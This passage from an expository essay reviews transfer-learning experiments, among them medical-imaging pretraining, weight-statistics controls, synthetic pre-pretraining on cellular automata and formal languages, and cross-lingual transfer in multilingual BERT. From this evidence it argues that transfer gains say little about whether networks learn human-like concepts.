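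Pretraining added little when there were a quarter of a million examples to train on. When Raghu and colleagues cut the retina set to 5,000 photographs, pretraining lifted ResNet-50 from 92.2 to 94.6 percent. But a network a third of its size reached 93.6 percent without pretraining and only 93.9 percent with it. They concluded that much of the benefit on small datasets came from compensating for a network too large for the task.

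"Transfusion: Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging" tested whether pretrained weights help because of their scale, apart from any features they encode. For each layer of the pretrained network, the researchers calculated the average and variance of the weights, then drew new random weights from a bell curve with the same average and variance. This destroys every learned feature but preserves the scale. ResNet-50 still trained markedly faster than it did from ordinary random weights. On 10,000 retina photographs, it scored 93.3 percent from ordinary random weights, 94.4 percent from the matched ones and 94.8 percent from the real pretrained weights, so matching the scale alone produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

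Some features did carry over. To find out which, the researchers used pretrained weights up to a certain depth and random weights above it. The lowest layers gave most of the gain in training speed, and the first layer gave the largest share. The researchers also compared each layer's activity before and after fine-tuning. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting state than randomly initialized ones only in the lowest layers. They needed the comparison with random networks because the first layer of a large network hardly changes during training even when it starts from random weights. An unchanged layer may be useful as it is, or the network may have so many weights that it can solve the task without changing that layer.

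The first layer's contribution also depended little on photographs. Raghu's team generated Gabor filters from a mathematical formula, scaled them to match the learned ones, and put them in the first layer of an otherwise random network. That network trained as quickly as one with a first layer pretrained on ImageNet. A formula for stripes contains no information about objects, so this kind of reuse supports step 2 but not step 3.

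When the layers were frozen, however, ImageNet features did far better than random features on the retinal images, though the gap was much smaller on chest X-rays. The pretrained network therefore did contain information useful for diagnosis, but with enough medical images, a network with all its layers trainable could learn the same things without pretraining.

### Shuffled pixels

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, made the pretrained features useless by changing the target pictures. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs, clip art and quick line drawings. Then they cut the target pictures into square blocks, shuffled the blocks, and repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller blocks until they were shuffling single pixels. In a final version, they shuffled the red, green and blue values separately, so that even the colours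 of individual pixels were lost. This left only each picture's collection of brightness values, with no stripes or snouts for a filter to detect.

Shuffling made every task harder, with or without pretraining. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage in accuracy from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage came from reusing visual features. On the line drawings, it didn't shrink steadily. But pretrained networks still learned the shuffled pictures about as quickly as unshuffled ones, while randomly initialized networks slowed down drastically.

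Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that feature reuse matters, especially for targets that look like the source, but that pretrained networks also benefit from low-level statistics of the data. They reasoned that shuffling the target pictures preserves only those statistics. But the network may not have been using them. A network whose weights are well suited to training could learn almost any task faster, including one whose pictures share no statistics with ImageNet. To distinguish shared statistics from well-suited weights, the researchers would have needed to include a network with Raghu's matched random weights in the same comparison, or use a source task with quite different pixel statistics.

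In a later experiment, *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (Yu and Guth, 2026) trained a small convolutional network to memorize arbitrary labels for squares of random coloured pixels, and then arbitrary labels for ordinary photographs. The network learned the second set faster than an untrained network did. For a while, each pass through the random pixels saved more than one pass through the photographs. Faster training therefore does not require shared data statistics, and easier optimization is the simpler explanation for the speedup that remained after shuffling. Yu and Guth measured only how quickly a network fits its training data, so their result does not explain why pretraining continued to improve accuracy on new line drawings.

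Other results from 2020 also suggest that gains in training speed and accuracy have separate causes. Neyshabur and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuned each one. The gain in training speed began to level off after about 10 passes through ImageNet, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about 60. The network therefore acquires whatever makes it quick to train long before it finishes learning the features that help with new photographs.

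Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also made many of the same mistakes, and a network with weights halfway between theirs worked as well as either of them, or slightly better. In pairs trained from random weights, the halfway network did much worse, even when both members had started from identical weights, so a shared starting point isn't enough to produce this result. Pretraining brings a network's weights into a region of good solutions, and they stay in that region during fine-tuning. On chest X-rays, the features of two fine-tuned networks were also far more alike than those of two networks trained from scratch. But their similarity to the original pretrained network, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.62 in the first layer to only 0.05 in the last block of layers, so most of what the fine-tuned networks shared near the output was learned during fine-tuning.

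### Real weights, matched weights and random weights

These two studies gave reason to suspect that the importance of feature reuse had been overstated. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison more widely, with four kinds of network and five medical datasets. They fine-tuned the networks from real ImageNet weights, from random weights matched to them in each layer's average and variance, or from ordinary random weights. The gap between real and matched weights measures the effect of the learned pattern, while the gap between matched and ordinary random weights measures the effect of the weight statistics.

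Two of the networks were vision transformers, a newer design. The simpler one, DeiT-S, divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and each layer calculates for every square how much information to take from each of the others. A convolutional network's filters are only a few pixels wide, which gives it a strong inductive bias towards combining neighbouring pixels. DeiT-S has almost no such bias, so it must learn from data that neighbouring squares usually belong together.

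The results below are for DeiT-S and ResNet-50. APTOS2019 has 3,662 photographs of retinas, ISIC 2019 has about 25,000 of skin lesions, and CheXpert has about 224,000 chest X-rays. Each dataset has its own scoring method, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Network and dataset | Real weights | Matched random weights | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, APTOS2019 | 0.894 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
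| DeiT-S, CheXpert | 0.792 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| ResNet-50, APTOS2019 | 0.888 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| ResNet-50, ISIC 2019 | 0.795 | 0.635 | 0.664 |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.796 |

DeiT-S on the small retina set gained 0.210 from pretraining. Weight statistics accounted for 0.037 of that, about a sixth, and the learned pattern for the rest. ResNet-50 on chest X-rays gained only 0.004. The other rows show that both the network and the data matter. DeiT-S benefited from the actual pretrained weights even with 224,000 X-rays, while ResNet-50 benefited from them when there were few images or when the images were relatively similar to ImageNet, such as close-up photographs of skin.

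This largely reconciles the earlier findings. Yosinski's source and target tasks both came from ImageNet, so the same features were useful for both. The medical experiments of 2019 and 2020 mostly used large convolutional networks and roughly 200,000 images that looked very different from the source images. Under those conditions, a network already has the right inductive bias and enough data to learn the rest. Matsoukas and colleagues describe this as an isolated case in which reuse matters least. They found strong evidence of reuse when pretraining helped a great deal.

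The two studies still disagree on how much weight statistics contribute. Matsoukas's team found that they supplied only 0.003 of ResNet-50's gain of 0.043 on APTOS2019, whereas Raghu's team had credited them with most of the gain on 10,000 similar photographs. The studies scored their networks differently and used different methods to set the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Raghu's team used fixed standard settings, while Matsoukas's team searched for suitable rates and gave ordinary random weights a higher one. An unsuitable rate would hold back ordinary random weights and so make a good starting scale look more valuable than it is. The difference in learning rates may explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

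To find out where reuse happened, the researchers gave pretrained weights to the first few blocks of layers and matched random weights to the rest. In DeiT-S, performance jumped once the early blocks had pretrained weights, and giving them to later blocks helped little. A version with only the first five of its twelve blocks did about as well as the whole network. In the convolutional networks, the benefit on small datasets was more modest and grew steadily with each additional block.

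### Newer networks and stricter controls

Matched random weights preserve only the average and variance of each layer, so the comparison counts every other property of the trained weights as feature reuse. Yu and Guth tested whether this is right, using a network with six convolutional layers and an output layer. The network memorized random labels for a set of photographs, then a different set of random labels. After about five passes of pretraining, each further pass shortened the second task by roughly one pass, although one set of random labels carries no information about the other.

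Yu and Guth looked for the source of the saving by resetting all but one type of weight. The final layer's weights had grown to almost 24 times their original overall size, and the layer's contribution vanished when they were shrunk back, so it had come from the weights' scale. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14 percent, and shrinking them made almost no difference. Their contribution came from a pattern that included their covariance, which describes which weights within a filter tend to rise and fall together. Some of the benefit remained when everything except the covariance was reset, but resetting the covariance removed it.

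A trained pattern can therefore speed up training even when learning about objects wouldn't help with the source task. The gap between real and matched weights in the 2022 table may reflect both this effect and features that are useful for diagnosis. Yu and Guth measured only training speed in one small network, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from this effect.

There is also evidence against the weight-statistics explanation. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk, 2026) tested networks that generate medical scans by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It scored them by a statistical distance between generated and real scans, where lower is better. ImageNet weights improved one network's score from 41.27 with ordinary random weights to 32.34, and another's from 19.05 to 16.43. Random weights that matched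 only the statistics of the ImageNet weights gave much worse scores than ordinary random weights, at 62.64 and 51.45.

Engineers choose the spread of ordinary random weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers. The spread in a trained network suits its particular pattern of weights, and there is no reason to expect it to suit random ones. Random weights matched to a trained network's spread had already done slightly worse than ordinary random weights for ResNet-50 on skin lesions. Raghu's team found that matching the scale of trained weights can speed up training in some networks, but scale does not explain transfer in general.

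Georgiou and colleagues also found large benefits on a large medical dataset of about 530,000 scans, unlike the studies of 2019 and 2020. ImageNet weights improved the networks that work directly on pixels by 21 to 34 percent. A pretrained network given a quarter of the scans did better than one trained from scratch on all of them. Generating a whole scan is probably harder than grading one, and these networks were transformers, the type that had gained most from pretraining in 2022.

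Some newer networks are pretrained on far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes medicine's shift from networks built for one task to large pretrained ones that developers adapt to many. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) examined how fine-tuning changes such networks. A layer's weights amplify some directions in its input more than others. They compared the 32 most amplified directions in each layer before and after fine-tuning, where an overlap of 1 means the directions were the same. In CLIP and two versions of DINO, which learn from ordinary images, the average overlap was about 0.99 after fine-tuning on everyday photographs. In networks pretrained on satellite data and fine-tuned on satellite tasks, it was about 0.54.

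The satellite networks often performed well anyway, because they learned much of what they needed during fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because the tasks differ, so Turkoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned both groups on the same two satellite tasks, using ordinary colour images. DINOv3 kept more of its main directions than any satellite network did, and beat the best of them by 9.6 and 7.0 points on the two tasks.

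High overlap does not prove reuse, for the reason Raghu's team gave. CROMA, a satellite network with separate parts for camera images and radar, illustrates the problem. When the researchers used the radar part on a task with camera images, it kept more of its original structure than the camera part did but scored only 40.7, compared with the camera part's 63.6. When they used the camera part on a radar task, much of its early and middle layers changed, and it performed as well as the radar part.

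A restricted form of fine-tuning, which can strengthen or weaken a network's existing directions but cannot add new ones, provides stronger evidence. On a task of outlining objects in photographs, DINOv3 scored 81.4 under this restriction and 77.5 with unrestricted fine-tuning, so its pretrained directions were evidently enough. On a crop-classification task, the satellite networks averaged 65.9 percent under the restriction and 83.9 percent without it, so the task required directions that pretraining had not given them. Step 2 thus holds much more for some pretrained networks than for others, and a good score after ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show which kind a network is.

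### Why reused features need not be concepts

Together, these experiments are good evidence for step 2 when target data are scarce or the network has few built-in assumptions about images, but they are much weaker evidence for step 3.

Wide transfer may be evidence against human-like concepts. In Yosinski's experiments, the stripe and colour-blob features in the network's lowest layers transferred most easily between tasks. The features that seemed to depend on kinds of things were near the top, and they transferred worst when the subject matter changed. Features that are useful for pictures of cats, kidneys and car parks probably represent something common to all pictures.

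Much of what DeiT-S reuses may be a general computational routine. Matsoukas's team found that its pretrained early layers combine information from nearby squares with information from distant ones. When DeiT-S started from matched random weights, training on the medical images didn't teach it to look at nearby squares. Convolutional networks have this ability by design, which would explain why they gain less from pretraining. Looking at a square's neighbours is very useful for grading a retina, but it involves no concept of an eye, a blood vessel or anything else. The experiments don't isolate how much of the 0.173 advantage of real over matched weights came from this ability, but it could plausibly account for a large part.

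Georgiou's team tested whether meaning or layout explained why pretraining helped their scan generators. They froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal activity to identify 19 kinds of medical finding. A network trained from scratch and one that started from ImageNet weights both reached an accuracy of about 0.56, but their image scores were 55.50 and 36.48, respectively. The researchers also measured whether each network represented nearby parts of a scan more similarly than distant parts. Across 12 networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with image quality and predicted about two-thirds of the benefit of pretraining.

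A correlation across 12 related networks doesn't prove that spatial organization causes better images. The classifier also tested only for medical findings, so it can show that pretraining didn't help by making medical categories easier to read, but not whether the ImageNet network had a concept of a dog. Still, in the same study, a network pretrained on CT and MRI scans and then fine-tuned to generate brain scans scored 36.73 (lower is better), while one fine-tuned directly from ImageNet scored 31.73. If the benefit depended on concepts shared by source and target, scans should have been the better source. ImageNet may have done better because its pictures are more varied, but the experiment didn't test the effect of diversity separately.

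In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Before and after fine-tuning, they generated the image that produced the strongest response in individual filters. In the lower layers, the preferred pattern usually stayed the same and only its colours changed. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of animal faces had become detectors for parts of human faces. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing the reuse of a concept, because a feature for eyes that works on both dogs and people applies to things that look quite different.

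But most of the face features in the higher layers had no visible counterpart before fine-tuning. Some appeared after the network had seen only 100 to 600 faces, which suggests that it learned them from the new data. The pictures are also limited as evidence, because a filter may respond to several unrelated things and the picture that activates it most shows only one of them. Szabó and colleagues warn that people readily find stories in ambiguous images.

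Medical networks that transfer well often organize their inputs differently, which suggests that successful transfer doesn't depend on one particular set of concepts. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 public networks of the kind that developers use as frozen feature extractors for diagnosis. In four of five types of medical image, the networks' features were more similar to one another than to those of a random network, but the networks shared few nearest neighbours. On chest X-rays, even two networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points placed mostly different images close together. Networks trained with the study's other four methods were much more similar, so the training method affects how far features converge.

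Meng and colleagues provide a way to state exactly what a transfer test requires. Take a set H of target tasks, each of which assigns an answer h(x) to every picture x. Two pictures x and x′ are equivalent for those tasks if

h(x) = h(x′) for every task h in H

Features are sufficient for all the tasks if they distinguish any two pictures that are not equivalent, even if they merge pictures that are. Adding a task to H can create new distinctions for the features to preserve, but it can't remove any. So an extra transfer test is informative only if it distinguishes some pictures that the earlier tests did not. Suppose that every wolf in every task stands in snow and nothing else does. Then a feature for snow and a feature for wolves have the same value on every picture, and no number of such tasks can tell them apart.

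## Pretraining on data without human meaning

It is hard to tell from experiments with photographs whether a network has transferred concepts of objects or other regularities that photographs share. Researchers can avoid this problem by pretraining a network on data generated by a simple program, in which nothing represents a dog, a road or a word. If this pretraining improves the network's performance on ordinary text or pictures, then pretraining can help even when the source data contains no human concepts. A transfer gain alone would not be enough to show that a network had acquired concepts.

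The argument depends on how likely a gain would be in each case:

strength of the evidence = P(gain | concepts) / P(gain | no concepts)

If networks pretrained on meaningless data rarely gained anything, the probability on the right would be tiny, and a gain would be strong evidence for concepts. If they gain about as often as other networks, the ratio is close to 1 and a gain is almost no evidence. The size of the gain also matters. If pretraining on meaningless data lowers error by 5 percent, a 5 percent gain from another source is uninformative, but a 50 percent gain is still informative.

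### Music, fractals and random labels

Some of the first experiments of this kind used music. Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on music and on artificial languages, then tested them on human languages, in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020). In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), they pretrained a small language model on artificial languages that each followed a single structural principle, then fine-tuned it on limited amounts of English, Japanese and Basque. They saw pretraining as a way to give a learner a chosen inductive bias, so that they could test how easily a learner with that bias picked up a real language.

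Vision researchers have pretrained networks on fractals and structured noise. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on altered copies of a single fractal image. After fine-tuning, these networks matched ones pretrained on ImageNet. A fractal contains no objects, but it shares some low-level statistics with photographs, such as similar patterns at different scales.

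Memorizing one set of random picture labels helped Yu and Guth's small network learn another set faster, even though the labels had no connection to the pictures.

Transfer also works in the opposite direction, from text to data that has little to do with language. Kevin Lu and colleagues reused language models for vision and protein folding, even though the meanings of English words can hardly help predict how a protein folds. Such results led Lee, Han and colleagues to propose, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), that text is good for pretraining mainly because of its structure, and that other richly structured data might provide some of the same benefit.

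### How random rules become training data

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. At each step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours, and all the cells follow the same rule. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network serves as the rule. Lee and colleagues turned such automata into training data as follows:

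1. A program fills a grid of 12 by 12 cells with random colours, chosen from ten. The grid wraps around at the edges, so every cell has eight neighbours.
2. The program creates a small network with random weights. For each cell, this network takes in the colours of the cell and its neighbours and gives each of the ten colours a score. The cell almost always takes the colour with the highest score. Nobody trains this network, so its random weights are the rule.
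3. The program applies the rule to the whole grid again and again, and records every grid.
4. It compresses the record with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and keeps the record only if the compressed version is more than half the original size. This removes automata that freeze or repeat themselves.
5. It cuts each grid into 36 squares of two by two cells and turns each square into a number. A square with the colours 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes 3 + 0×10 + 7×100 + 1×1,000 = 1,703. There are 10,000 possible squares, and each counts as one token, the unit that a language model predicts. In text, a token is a word or part of a word.
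6. It writes out the tokens row by row, with a marker before and after each grid. A grid takes up 38 tokens, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens covers about 27 successive grids.

A transformer then trains on these sequences as it would on text, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Every sequence has its own rule, so memorizing earlier sequences helps little. The model has to work out from the first few grids which neighbourhoods produce which colours, then apply that rule to the next grid.

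Researchers call this extra stage pre-pretraining, or a warm-up, because ordinary training on text follows it. Lee and colleagues carried over all the weights except those in the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for each possible next token. Both depend on the particular tokens, and a token such as square 1,703 has no counterpart in English. They froze no weights, so training on text could change all of them.

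### What the warm-up changed

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 15 means that, on average, predicting the next token is as hard for the model as guessing among 15 equally likely ones. After training on about 9 billion tokens from web pages, a model with 1.6 billion weights reached a perplexity of 14.66 without the warm-up and 13.82 with it. The warm-up used only 164 million tokens.

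Across web text, mathematics and computer code, models with 1.6 or 3 billion weights that had the warm-up ended with perplexities 4 to 6 percent lower than models without it. They also reached the other models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, even counting the warm-up tokens.

Lee and colleagues also tried text as the warm-up. With 164 million tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, the final perplexity was 14.69, no better than without a warm-up. They then increased the text warm-up to 1.6 billion tokens and let the model keep its embeddings. The automaton warm-up still led to 5 percent lower perplexity and made training 1.4 times as fast.

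This doesn't mean that automata teach more than text does, because all the models went on to train on billions of tokens of text, so a text warm-up mostly just added a little more text. The procedure may also have put the text warm-up at a disadvantage. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that resetting the training algorithm between two stages of text, as earlier studies had done, made the final model worse.

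The gains on reasoning tests were small and uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent with four attempts but fell from 15.4 to 15.0 percent with one. There was no reliable gain on HumanEval, a programming test.

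To find out which parts of the model carried the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of them to random weights between the two stages. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Resetting the attention layers removed most of the benefit on both web text and code. Keeping the feed-forward layers hurt performance somewhat on web text, perhaps because they had specialized in automata.

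Each attention layer contains several heads, which look up information in different ways. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a sequence and A appears again, the head looks back at B. Lee and colleagues tested their models on random strings of automaton tokens, each repeated once. After the warm-up, the models had 22 times as many heads that looked back at the right token as networks with random weights did. Text training also produces induction heads, so the warm-up may give a language model a routine it would otherwise have to learn from text.

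### Whether the gain survives a better baseline

In a control experiment on a smaller model, Lee and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones that had similar statistics. Perplexity was 17.83 with no warm-up, 17.77 with the matched random weights, and 16.32 with the pretrained weights. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the learned pattern of weights.

But a model may need that pattern only if its random starting values are poorly chosen. Stern and colleagues repeated one of the experiments and got a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity, compared with the original 8.6 percent. They then changed one setting, reducing the standard deviation of the embeddings' random starting values from 1, as in the original code, to 0.02. With this change, the model without a warm-up improved by 9.0 percent and caught up with the model that had one.

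The two findings are compatible. The attention layers learned something from the warm-up that may have helped the model handle oversized embeddings. Stern and colleagues did not readjust the length of the warm-up for the new setting, so the comparison doesn't rule out a smaller gain.

In their further experiments, warm-ups on automata and on strings of brackets both helped when there were only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even against the best starting weights they tried. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared. When they held total computation fixed, so that a warm-up reduced the training on text, the warm-up never improved predictions of new text. Even with just 100 million tokens of text, going through them again was more useful than training on synthetic data.

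Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with larger models. They measured accuracy on ten tests of reading, science and common sense. For models with 3 billion weights, a bracket warm-up raised the average score by 1.3 points and an automaton warm-up by 1.2, while a text warm-up of the same length raised it by 0.2. At 7 billion weights, the bracket warm-up still raised the average by 0.6 points. However, they trained most configurations only once and did not vary the starting weights, the factor that mattered most in Stern's reproduction.

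The benefit is fairly well established when text is scarce but uncertain when it is plentiful. The benefit with scarce text is enough to raise a problem for step 3, because arguments from transfer usually rely on scarce target data.

### Brackets, lists and molecules

Automata are only one source of meaningless data. Jiang and colleagues use the term "procedural data" for anything a simple algorithm produces, such as copied, reversed or sorted lists. They also used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the simplest one they tried, every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket, as in ([{}]).

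Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, argued that formal languages help most when they contain the kinds of dependency found in human language and a transformer can learn them. A closing bracket depends on an opening one some distance back, much as a verb depends on its subject. After first training on brackets, a model with a billion weights reached the same error as a model without that training, while using a third fewer tokens. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained crucial to the model's later performance on grammar tests.

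*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports less steady results. The warm-up sometimes helped in some of an experiment's three runs and hurt in others, although most artificial languages consistently helped the smallest models learn English.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether training on brackets teaches a model something like grammar, using 12 combinations of four training-text mixtures and three model sizes. On a test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the bracket warm-up gave a steady improvement in only one combination. On a test of repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, it helped in all 12, and steadily in seven. The model seems to have learned to find and retrieve earlier items, which is useful for grammar but also for many other tasks.

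Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models learn different routines from different data. They pretrained tiny transformers on procedural data and then trained them on simple tasks. In one task, the model received 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of a given symbol. Pretraining on nested brackets raised accuracy on this task from 11 to 98 percent, but lowered accuracy on a form of addition from 76 to 36 percent. If pretraining had only made the weights easier to train, it should have helped with both tasks.

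Transferring the useful routine could also carry over weights that hurt performance on the new task. After Jiang and colleagues pretrained a model to copy lists, it recalled the right partner 19 percent of the time when they transferred all its layers, and 99 percent of the time when they transferred only the attention layers and reset the others.

Jiang and colleagues found that in larger models, the attention layers mattered more for pure computer code and the feed-forward layers mattered more for natural language. That conflicts with Lee's result for web text, so which layers provide the benefit probably depends on the source data, the model or both.

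The groups also disagree about training models to remove duplicates from lists. Jiang and colleagues found this exercise among the most useful, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it lowered test scores by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi's team suggest that it is harmful because a model can solve it by keeping track of which items it has seen, without retrieving any particular one. But their warm-up used about a billion tokens, compared with a few million in Jiang's main experiments, and Jiang's team noticed that too much training on this exercise made transfer worse. The amount of training may explain the disagreement, although nobody has tested this directly.

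Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, extended the method to chemistry. Their model reads molecules as text, with letters for atoms, brackets for branches and numbers for rings. They gave it a procedural warm-up, trained it on 250,000 molecules, and fine-tuned it to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. A warm-up on reversing sequences lowered the error by 4.8 percent compared with the baseline. A public version of the model, trained on about 100 million molecules with no warm-up, had 5.35 percent less error than the baseline.

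The reversal warm-up was more useful in the end than the bracket warm-up, even though reversing a sequence has no obvious connection with chemistry and brackets look much more like the notation for molecules. Brackets gave the model a better start when it began training on molecules, but that lead soon shrank. The automaton warm-up made no clear difference.

The comparison with 100 million molecules is less impressive than it sounds, because more molecules did not always help. On another dataset, with only 642 molecules, the public model did 12 percent worse than the one trained on 250,000. Reversal produced smaller gains of 1.9 and 2.6 percent on the other two datasets, and the 2.6 percent gain could easily have been due to chance.

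### The case for general computational routines

Low-level data statistics are a poor explanation for these gains. Automaton tokens resemble words in that a few are very common and most are rare. But Friedemann and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which preserved its length and the frequency of every token. When they pretrained on the shuffled data and fine-tuned directly on molecules, the benefit disappeared for all five kinds of procedural data, including automata. Jiang and colleagues got the same result on their simple tasks. The network must have learned something about the order of the tokens.

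Human concepts are an equally poor explanation for the transfer. Nothing in an automaton represents an animal, a place or a feeling, and Lee and colleagues discarded the embeddings, the part of the model most closely tied to particular tokens. The remaining explanation is that the model learned general computational routines for matching, copying and inferring rules. These routines are useful for text because texts repeat names, refer back to earlier events and follow local conventions.

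An induction head responds when two tokens are the same, but Lee's test used exact repetitions, so it doesn't show that the head has the human concept of sameness, which also covers two photographs of one face. Even if such routines did count as very abstract concepts, they would give little support to the claim that networks acquire the concepts of dogs, roads or honesty.

A better objection is that people still influenced the data. Hu and colleagues chose brackets because they resemble grammar. Lee and colleagues found that complicated automata helped most with web text and simpler ones with code, and selected their data accordingly. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) went further. They gave a language model a short sample of the target text, had it repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the data, and kept only the changes that improved later performance. This selection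 transmits information about which patterns in human language are useful, but not about what any word means. Routines selected this way are still not concepts of the things that texts describe.

Models trained on text could still learn concepts as well as such routines, because text contains both repeated patterns and information about things such as dogs. The experiments make transfer weaker evidence of concepts, but they don't show that these models lack them.

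### How the gains compare with ordinary pretraining

Warm-ups considerably reduce the amount of ordinary data that models need, but models still need most of it. The table lists the share of tokens that a model with a warm-up needed to match one without.

| Source | Warm-up data | Weights in the model | Share of tokens still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Automata | 3 billion | about 63% |
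| Hu and colleagues | Brackets | 1 billion | 67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | List operations | 124 million | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Merged lists | 1.3 billion | 66% |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Brackets | 3 billion | at most 75% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared test scores, and the other studies compared how well the models predicted text. None of them varied the starting weights as Stern and colleagues did, so some of the savings might be smaller against a better baseline.

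The warm-up contributes much less still when measured by prediction error, which is usually the logarithm of perplexity. Suppose Lee's model had started by spreading its guesses evenly over 10,000 tokens, fewer than its text vocabulary contained. Its error would have started at ln 10,000, or about 9.21. Training on text alone reduced the error to ln 14.66, or 2.69, and adding the warm-up reduced it to ln 13.82, or 2.63. The warm-up therefore accounts for less than 1 percent of the total improvement. This somewhat understates its value, because much of the early improvement comes from just learning which words are common.

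A warm-up cannot replace language training, mainly because it contains none of the facts or word meanings that a language model needs. Practice with automata cannot teach a model that Paris is in France or that "bank" has two meanings. The skills it does teach may not last either. Stern and colleagues found that their models' performance on the warm-up data began to deteriorate as soon as text training started. The useful routines could survive this decline, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a warm-up gives a model a permanent foundation.

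Very small models may gain nothing from such pretraining. Gu and colleagues trained transformers with 690,000 weights on four collections of text and code. On three of them, models pretrained on Jiang's procedural data ended up slightly worse than models with no pretraining. Pretraining on the programs that Gu's language model had improved worked better, but its lead over other synthetic data shrank from 0.78–1.55 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.06–0.14 points after 20,000.

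The benefit of pretraining on real data can fade in the same way. Gu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which networks trained from scratch to locate objects in pictures caught up with ImageNet-pretrained ones when they trained for longer. In such cases, pretraining on either meaningful or meaningless data saves training time, but the final accuracy gives little reason to think that either kind of data taught the networks concepts.

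A network pretrained on meaningless data would therefore be a useful control in any transfer experiment. Suppose the bakery's programmer also tried a network pretrained on fractals. If it identified croissants as well as the one pretrained on photographs, she would have no reason to think the photographs had taught her network any concepts the task required. If it did much worse, the difference could not be due to general routines that both networks had learned, but it could still be due to textures and other features specific to photographs.

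## Transfer between languages, and the features behind it

Transfer between languages comes closer to isolating meaning than transfer between sets of photographs, where a pretrained network may succeed because both sets share textures. An English sentence and its Japanese translation mean the same thing but share almost no words or characters. A network that learns a task from English examples and can then do it in Japanese must therefore be using something other than the words themselves.

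### Training in one language and testing in another

The usual experiment starts with a model pretrained on text in many languages. A developer fine-tunes it on a task with examples from one language, then tests it in another with no further training. This removes one of the main rival explanations for transfer, that well-scaled weights make learning faster, because the model doesn't train on the task in the second language. If it succeeds, it must be reusing features that the two languages share. That makes step 2 fairly secure, but leaves open what those features represent.

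Much of the early work used multilingual BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained to fill in hidden words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The training data didn't identify which sentences were translations of each other. In *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Telmo Pires, Eva Schlinger and Dan Garrette (2019) fine-tuned the model to label parts of speech in Urdu and tested it on Hindi. It labelled 91 percent of the words correctly, although Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari. When fine-tuned on English and tested on Japanese, it labelled only about half the words correctly. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language, while English and Japanese have very different word order, so the shared features seemed to depend on grammar as well as meaning.

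Multilingual text also contains names, numerals and borrowed words that look the same in several languages, and these could have connected one language to another. Karthikeyan K and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed this overlap by replacing every character of their English text with a character that appeared nowhere else. Models pretrained on this disguised English and a second language transferred between the two about as well as before. Scrambling word order made transfer worse but didn't eliminate it, and word frequencies alone were not enough to support transfer.

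In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Mikel Artetxe, Sebastian Ruder and Dani Yogatama (2020) transferred an English model to a second language without multilingual pretraining. They pretrained a transformer on English, froze its layers, and trained only a new set of embeddings for the second language. Separately, they fine-tuned the English model on an English task. Then they replaced its English embeddings with the new ones and tested it in the second language, where it was competitive with multilingual BERT.

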